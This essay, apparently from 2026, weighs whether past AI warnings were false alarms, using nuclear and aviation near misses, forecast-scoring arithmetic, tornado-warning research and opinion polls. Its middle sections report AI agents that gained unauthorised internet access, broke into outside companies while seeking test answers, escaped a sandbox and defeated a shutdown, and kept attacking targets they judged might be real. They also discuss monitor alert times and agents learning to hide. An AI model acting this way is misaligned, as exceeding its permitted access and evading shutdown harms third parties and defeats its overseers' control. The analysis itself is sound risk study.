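Industries with longer records show that a near miss can be a good predictor of disaster. On 24 September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Instruments misled the operators, who cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at 9% power, and after about twenty minutes someone understood the problem and closed another valve. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to send operators new instructions, but it had not done so by March 1979, when a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling water, but their reactor was at 97% power, and about half its core melted.

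The incident at Davis-Besse was a good predictor of the accident at Three Mile Island because the two had the same causes, low power had limited the damage at Davis-Besse, and nobody had fixed the problem afterwards. OpenAI's case has some of these features. A team there saw unauthorised internet access and activity on the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what was happening. The damage may have been small partly because the agents were looking for test answers. The same kind of failure could be much worse with more capable agents pursuing a more dangerous goal.

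On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found records of 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner had passed close to each other there. On 85 of them, the two were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Any single close pass was a poor predictor of a collision, since thousands of others ended harmlessly, but together they indicated that the helicopter route left too little room for error. The authorities had not changed the route before the collision.

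But near misses can also occur while a field is becoming safer. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent more than two million confidential reports to a NASA programme for American aviation. Airline travel became far safer over the same decades, partly because people used such reports to fix problems. More reports may mean only that people have become more willing to file them. The 2026 disclosures are somewhat similar, because Anthropic looked for its incidents only after OpenAI had admitted to one.

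The comparison with AI has limits. Engineers in 1977 could work out what a stuck valve would do at full power, but nobody can make the equivalent calculation for a model several times as capable. There has also been no AI catastrophe to compare the near misses with. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that safety arguments for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

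### Whether control is improving

Anthropic thinks its three cases were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' goals, because it had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) likewise noted that the models had not technically escaped. The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest, Claude Opus 4.7, carried on. Mythos 5 considered that the targets might be real but again concluded that it was in a simulation. The newest, a research model, stopped. Anthropic calls this grounds for "cautious optimism", but warns that three cases are not a controlled comparison.

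That warning is necessary because each model faced a different situation. The explanation about simulations is only partly reassuring, because Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company's systems were real, and this did not lead it to stop in any of them.

OpenAI's record between July and September is better evidence of improvement. Its agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and the alert that led the company to stop them came 54 days later. In September, the alert came within 15 minutes and the model was stopped within three hours. The known damage was also smaller, falling from an intrusion into another company to some questions sent to a chatbot. OpenAI also calculates that if its newer monitors had been running in July, they would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

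But in September the sandbox failed, and then the automatic shutdown failed too. Kahn thought the escape suggested that the August repairs were insufficient. The research firm Transluce also reported evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not addressed this when Kahn wrote. If Transluce is right, there was more than one escape in September, and the contrast with July is less impressive.

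According to Mills, some people at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face incident as a one-off and expect later incidents to be milder. Other executives and safety researchers doubt that companies can prevent every kind of misbehaviour, because capable models find methods that no human thought to block. Both groups could be right for a while. If better safeguards halve the rate of escapes per test but companies run ten times as many tests, there will be five times as many escapes.

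A falling number of incidents would therefore be welcome but hard to interpret, especially if future agents are better at hiding. Knowing what ended each incident would be more informative. A near miss is evidence of control when a monitor catches the agent early and a shutdown works as designed. If the agent stopped only because it ran out of ideas or a victim happened to notice, the incident is closer to the one at Davis-Besse, where the reactor happened to be running at only 9% power.

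## What the cases share and where they differ

The break-ins of 2026 bear out one warning, Max Tegmark's forecast that smaller disasters would come before a large one. The other seven have either done worse or not yet been properly tested.

| Warning | Harm | Horizon | Precondition in place? | Precautions | Outcome by December 2026 | How far it counts against the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
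| GPT-2 (2019) | Fake news, impersonation, spam, phishing | One or two years, by Jack Clark's estimate | Yes, from November 2019 | Nine-month staged release | Misuse came later, mostly with better models | Strongly on timing and on GPT-2 itself, little on the kinds of misuse |
| Pause letter (2023) | Untruth, lost jobs, loss of control | None | Unknown | No pause, some regulation | No catastrophe, much cheap machine-made text | Somewhat on urgency, little otherwise |
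| Extinction statement (2023) | Human extinction | None | No | Some regulation | No catastrophe | Hardly at all |
| Senate testimony (2023) | AI help with large biological attacks | July 2026 | Partly | Filters on the main models | Models supply much expert knowledge, no known attack | Weakly |
| Election fakes (2023–24) | Disrupted elections | End of 2024 | Yes | Weak filters, existing law | Few fakes, little effect | Strongly for flat predictions, hardly for "may" |
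| *AI 2027* (2025) | AI takeover, then extinction | Late 2027 and 2030 in the story | Not yet | Few | Fast progress, no takeover | Not at all so far |
| Claude Mythos (2026) | Severe damage from hacking | "Soon" | Partly, since the public has only filtered versions | Limited release, repairs, filters | No known disaster | Weakly |
| Tegmark's lesser disasters (2023) | AI accidents short of catastrophe | None | Yes | Some, and several failed | Agents broke into outside companies | It counts in the warning's favour |

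Only the warnings about GPT-2 and election fakes have lost much credibility. In both cases the date passed, the tools existed, and the precautions were too weak or too brief to explain the result. Both warnings also concerned fairly mild harms. Nobody can yet test the warnings of extinction in the same way, because the systems they describe don't exist. This is partly unavoidable, since a mistaken warning can be disproved sooner if the harm needs only existing tools. As a result, the critics' best evidence is about spam and faked videos, and the defenders have the least evidence for their most important claims.

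The four warnings about misuse, which concerned GPT-2, biology, elections and Mythos, were also roughly right about what the models could do or would soon be able to do, but the harm came late, stayed small or has not come. Besides a capable model, an attacker needs a motive, other skills and a victim whose defences fail. So it is reasonable to trust a lab's account of what its model can do more than its estimate of the damage. Estimates of the damage from loss of control may not deserve the same doubt, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need anyone to want the attack.

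### Ten warnings at 10%

A harm with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times in ten, so one quiet outcome is weak evidence against a person who gave that figure. Even ten independent warnings at 10% will all come to nothing fairly often:

0.9¹⁰ = 35%

When a series of predicted harms doesn't occur, we can learn from it by comparing the warner's forecasts with a rival's. A sceptic, for example, might have given each of the same ten harms a 1% chance.

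| Harms that happen, out of ten | Probability if the warner's 10% is right | Probability if the sceptic's 1% is right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 90% | 2.6 to 1 for the sceptic |
| One | 39% | 9% | 4.2 to 1 for the warner |
| Two or more | 26% | 0.4% | About 60 to 1 for the warner |

If a warner gives each of ten harms a 10% chance and is exactly right, the most likely result is that one harm happens and nine do not. That result favours the warner over the sceptic, even though a critic can truthfully say that nine of the ten harms did not happen.

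This kind of scoring requires many warnings with stated probabilities. Of the eight warnings in the first table, only *AI 2027* came with anything like a stated probability. Readers have to supply their own numbers for Amodei's "substantial risk" and Schmidt's "mess", and someone who gives such a warning can later choose the reading that best fits what happened.

A fair score also has to include the harms that nobody warned about. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) describes how the US National Weather Service sorts tornado cases into hits, misses, false alarms and all-clears. The service then calculates both the share of its warnings that were false and the share of tornadoes it warned about. In the five years before the study, 74% of its warnings were false alarms. Critics of AI warnings usually calculate only the first share.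 The second would count against anyone who gave an all-clear before the break-ins of 2026, and also against the warners, since OpenAI's 2019 list left out the cheap text that people now write for profit.

### Warnings with a common source

The 35% figure depends on the ten warnings being independent, but warnings about AI are not. Dario Amodei was involved in four of the eight cases: he co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, signed the extinction statement, testified to the Senate and runs the company that withheld Mythos. Many of the people giving warnings also share assumptions, such as that new abilities quickly lead to harm.

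Suppose ten warnings all depend on that assumption, and it has a 20% chance of being true. If it is true, each harm has a 50% chance of happening, and if it is false, none of them will happen. Each warning still has a 10% chance of coming true, but the chance that all ten come to nothing is now:

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5¹⁰ = 80%

Defenders can therefore say that ten quiet outcomes don't discredit someone who put the risk at 10% each time. But the same outcomes reduce the probability of the shared assumption from 20% to about one in 4,000. A defender who argues that the warnings were connected has to accept that reduction as well.

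The cases are only loosely connected. If election fakes do less harm in a given year than predicted, that is some evidence against the idea that new AI abilities quickly become harmful, but it has almost no bearing on whether a superintelligent system would obey its makers. Critics overstate their case when they count every quiet outcome as another failure of the same theory. Defenders of the warnings make a similar mistake if they treat a break-in by an AI agent as support for every fear about AI.

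### How each side picks its examples

Suppose experts gave 100 warnings and ten came true. A critic could accurately list ten failures, and a defender could accurately list ten successes. The critics' histories of false alarms are mostly selective in this way, and so are the defenders' stories of ignored warnings, such as that of the engineer who wanted new instructions for reactor operators before Three Mile Island. These accounts show that warnings can fail or succeed, but not how often they do.

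Both sides also claim some of the same examples. Before 2000, programmers feared that computers storing years as two digits would fail at the new year, and companies and governments paid for extensive repairs. Little went wrong, which defenders credit to the repairs. Critics reply that countries that prepared much less also had few problems. Defenders answer that those countries had fewer old computers, or used software that others had already repaired. Classifying the case correctly requires settling that dispute, and people tend to settle it in favour of their own side.

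The remedy is to fix a rule for choosing warnings before looking at what followed. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament did this by setting its questions in advance, and its results showed no link between accuracy and worry about the long-term risks. The eight warnings in the table were not chosen this way. They became famous partly because they were dramatic, so the share of them that came true is a poor guide to warnings in general. Duller forecasts, such as those about fraud or faulty software, might have a better record.

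### Why most good warnings may be false alarms

A warning can be worth giving even when the harm will probably not happen. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, used a game that makes this easy to calculate. The player manages a company that keeps roads free of ice. Each night the player can spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature falls to freezing. Salting is worthwhile when the chance of freezing is above 20%, because 20% of $5,000 is $1,000. In general, a precaution that fully prevents a loss is worth taking when:

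probability of the harm > cost of the precaution ÷ size of the loss

The game lasts 60 nights, and the temperature falls to freezing on 18 of them. A computer program advises salting whenever the chance of freezing reaches a set level. The costs below follow from LeClerc's figures.

| Program advises salt from | Nights it advises salt | False alarms | Freezing nights it misses | Cost of following it |
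|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 |

The cheapest policy gives a false alarm almost two times in three. Raising the level to 40% eliminates most false alarms, but the company then pays far more in penalties than it saves on salt.

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and some precaution would halve its probability. If the precaution costs $10 billion, it is worth taking when the chance of catastrophe is above 0.2%. If it costs $1 trillion, the chance has to be above 20%. Someone who puts the chance at 10% should therefore support the precaution at the lower price and oppose it at the higher one. Three years without a catastrophe might lower that person's estimate to 9.1%, which changes neither decision. Showing that a forecast has become less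 likely to come true does not by itself show that a precaution is a waste of money.

### The objection that this excuses any alarm

This rule seems to justify a precaution against almost anything if the possible loss is large enough. Philosophers call the extreme version Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward tomorrow so immense that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to outweigh the money. A warner who talks about the end of humanity can use the same trick, knowingly or not. Critics add that such a warner never has to admit a mistake, because a catastrophe given a 1% chance will probably not happen even if the estimate is right.

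The rule has limits. Precautions can cause harm, by delaying medicines or giving governments powers they won't give up, and those losses belong in the calculation. Alarms also compete for money. Responding to fifty of them at $10 billion each would cost $500 billion. Most importantly, somebody has to justify the probability. Weather forecasters can defend a 20% chance of frost by checking how often frost occurred on the thousands of earlier nights when they said 20%. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes. The objection therefore succeeds against someone who cites the size of the loss in place of evidence that it is likely. It is much weaker against precautions cheap enough to be justified even by sceptical estimates of the probability.

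### What a warner owes in return

People who ask others to pay for precautions against an unlikely harm should make it possible to catch them out. At a minimum, they should state:

- a probability, or at least a range;
- a date, or a threshold of ability, by which the harm should have come if they are right;
- what they would have to see, or fail to see, before they changed their minds, and by how much.

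For example, a warner might give a 10% chance that an AI system causes a loss of human control within five years of being able to do all AI research by itself. The warner might add that three years without a serious incident would halve that estimate. Nobody can score this forecast until such a system exists, but critics would know when the five years began, and the warner couldn't quietly change the start date. The doctor in Scott Alexander's story could likewise have named a dose at which he would admit the drug was safe.

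If a predicted harm would leave nobody to check the forecast, the forecast should name earlier signs that people can check. Naming such signs is the best feature of *AI 2027*. Some evidence is too dangerous to publish, as Amodei said about biology. In that case, the person giving the warning can show the evidence to independent experts and still publish the forecast. Critics who say there is nothing to fear should accept the same terms and name events that would alarm them. Otherwise, they are as hard to correct as someone who predicts a catastrophe without giving a date.

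People who issue warnings may worry that giving a low probability will lead others to ignore them, or that giving a date will make them look foolish once it passes. Research on false alarms suggests they have less reason to worry about giving probabilities than about giving dates.

### Whether false alarms cost credibility

Gary Marcus fears that premature alarms about AI will lead people to ignore a real one. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied this effect in laboratory experiments published in 1984. He told volunteers that they would receive a strong electric shock at a certain time, then cancelled it. He measured their fear by their heart rate and skin conductance. After one cancelled threat, they reacted less fearfully to the next. The drop was larger when the first threat had seemed very likely and when the second resembled it. Explaining why he had cancelled the shock did not restore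 his credibility.

Breznitz also gave some volunteers three warnings in a row and three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who acted did so as soon as the first warning began.

If these results apply to AI, failed warnings should reduce trust most when they were confident and when the new warning resembles the old one, as the warning about Mythos resembled the one about GPT-2. But a volunteer waiting for a shock feels personally threatened and learns within minutes that no shock is coming, and few people have waited for an AI catastrophe in that way.

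Tornadoes provide evidence from real life. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm ratios. It found that a ratio one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas) raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%, other things being equal. It also found that false alarms and advance notice affected casualties by about the same amount, so forecasters couldn't save lives simply by trading one against the other. Forecasters have since set a higher threshold for warnings, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

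Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Trainor and colleagues came closer to observing this by surveying people within a month of real tornado warnings. Residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. They estimated that a ten-percentage-point increase in a county's false-alarm rate lowered the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by about 39%.

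These people did not seem to know how many false alarms they had received. Asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although most areas had a false alarm rate above 50%. That makes simple distrust a doubtful explanation. Either people learn from false alarms without noticing, or the counties differ in some way the researchers did not measure. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about their result and note that earlier studies of hurricanes and floods had mostly found no such effect. Their respondents were also fairly forgiving, with 41% describing a false alarm as a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen and 35% describing it as a warning without good cause.

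In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) used the road-salting game to test two remedies, giving fewer false alarms and telling people the probability. In LeClerc's fuller account, 388 students took part and the analysis covers 354. Some saw only the program's advice, at one of the four levels in the table, and others also saw the chance of freezing. A control group got a temperature forecast without advice.

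Cutting the false-alarm rate from 64% to 60% made no significant difference to the students' trust, their decisions or how closely they followed the advice. Adding the probability to the advice helped more. At the 20% level, students who saw only the advice chose what it recommended 11% more often than the control group did, and those who also saw the probability did so 20% more often. Students who saw the probability also made better decisions, and their average trust rose from 2.4 to 2.8 on a six-point scale, though the rise in trust could be due to chance.

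The students who got the most false alarms did worst on most measures. But the decisions of those who got the fewest matched the program's advice no more often than the control group's did by chance, perhaps because the program had missed so many freezing nights. So missed events, as well as false alarms, can reduce a warner's influence.

This is decent evidence for stating probabilities, but a limited guide to how much false alarms matter. The rates ranged only from 53% to 68%, and the students were playing for a few dollars. They also learned the result after every choice, whereas someone who hears that AI may cause extinction this century could wait a lifetime to find out whether it does.

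Australian bushfires are closer to AI in that respect, because residents hear warnings every year about disasters that may be decades apart. Bushfire CRC's *Risk perception and warning fatigue* summarises a thesis by Brenda Mackie, who found that repeated warnings reduced people's attention and changed how they thought about their own risk. This fatigue was greatest at the start of the fire season and then declined. If the same is true of AI, people may tire of warnings in quiet times but still listen once the danger seems close.

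### American opinion in 2026

Americans still worry about AI after years without a catastrophe. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In 2023, around the time of the pause letter and the extinction statement, 46% of the 20,810 adults YouGov surveyed were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI would end the human race.

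The 27-point difference probably exaggerates the change, because a threat to survival is a broader idea than the end of the human race. Wording matters a lot in such polls. When YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* asked about "a technology" instead of AI, 41% were concerned. Quinnipiac asked the same question twice, which allows a better comparison, though the question was about everyday life. According to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), 55% of Americans in March expected AI to do them more harm than good, up 11 points from a year earlier.

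In October the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

These polls count against the idea that failed warnings have already used up the public's patience. They can't show that the failures did no damage, because concern might have risen further without those failures. People also had new reasons to worry, including lost jobs and the summer's break-ins. The polls aren't evidence that the warnings are correct, because a majority can worry about a danger that isn't real.

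Concern also doesn't always lead to action. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. In the tornado survey, people acted less after false alarms that they barely seemed to remember, and repeated warnings about AI might similarly have left voters worried but unwilling to do much. Voters may equally have thought that prices or wars were more urgent, or that nothing they did would make a difference. The poll ended on 3 June, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so AI may rank higher now.
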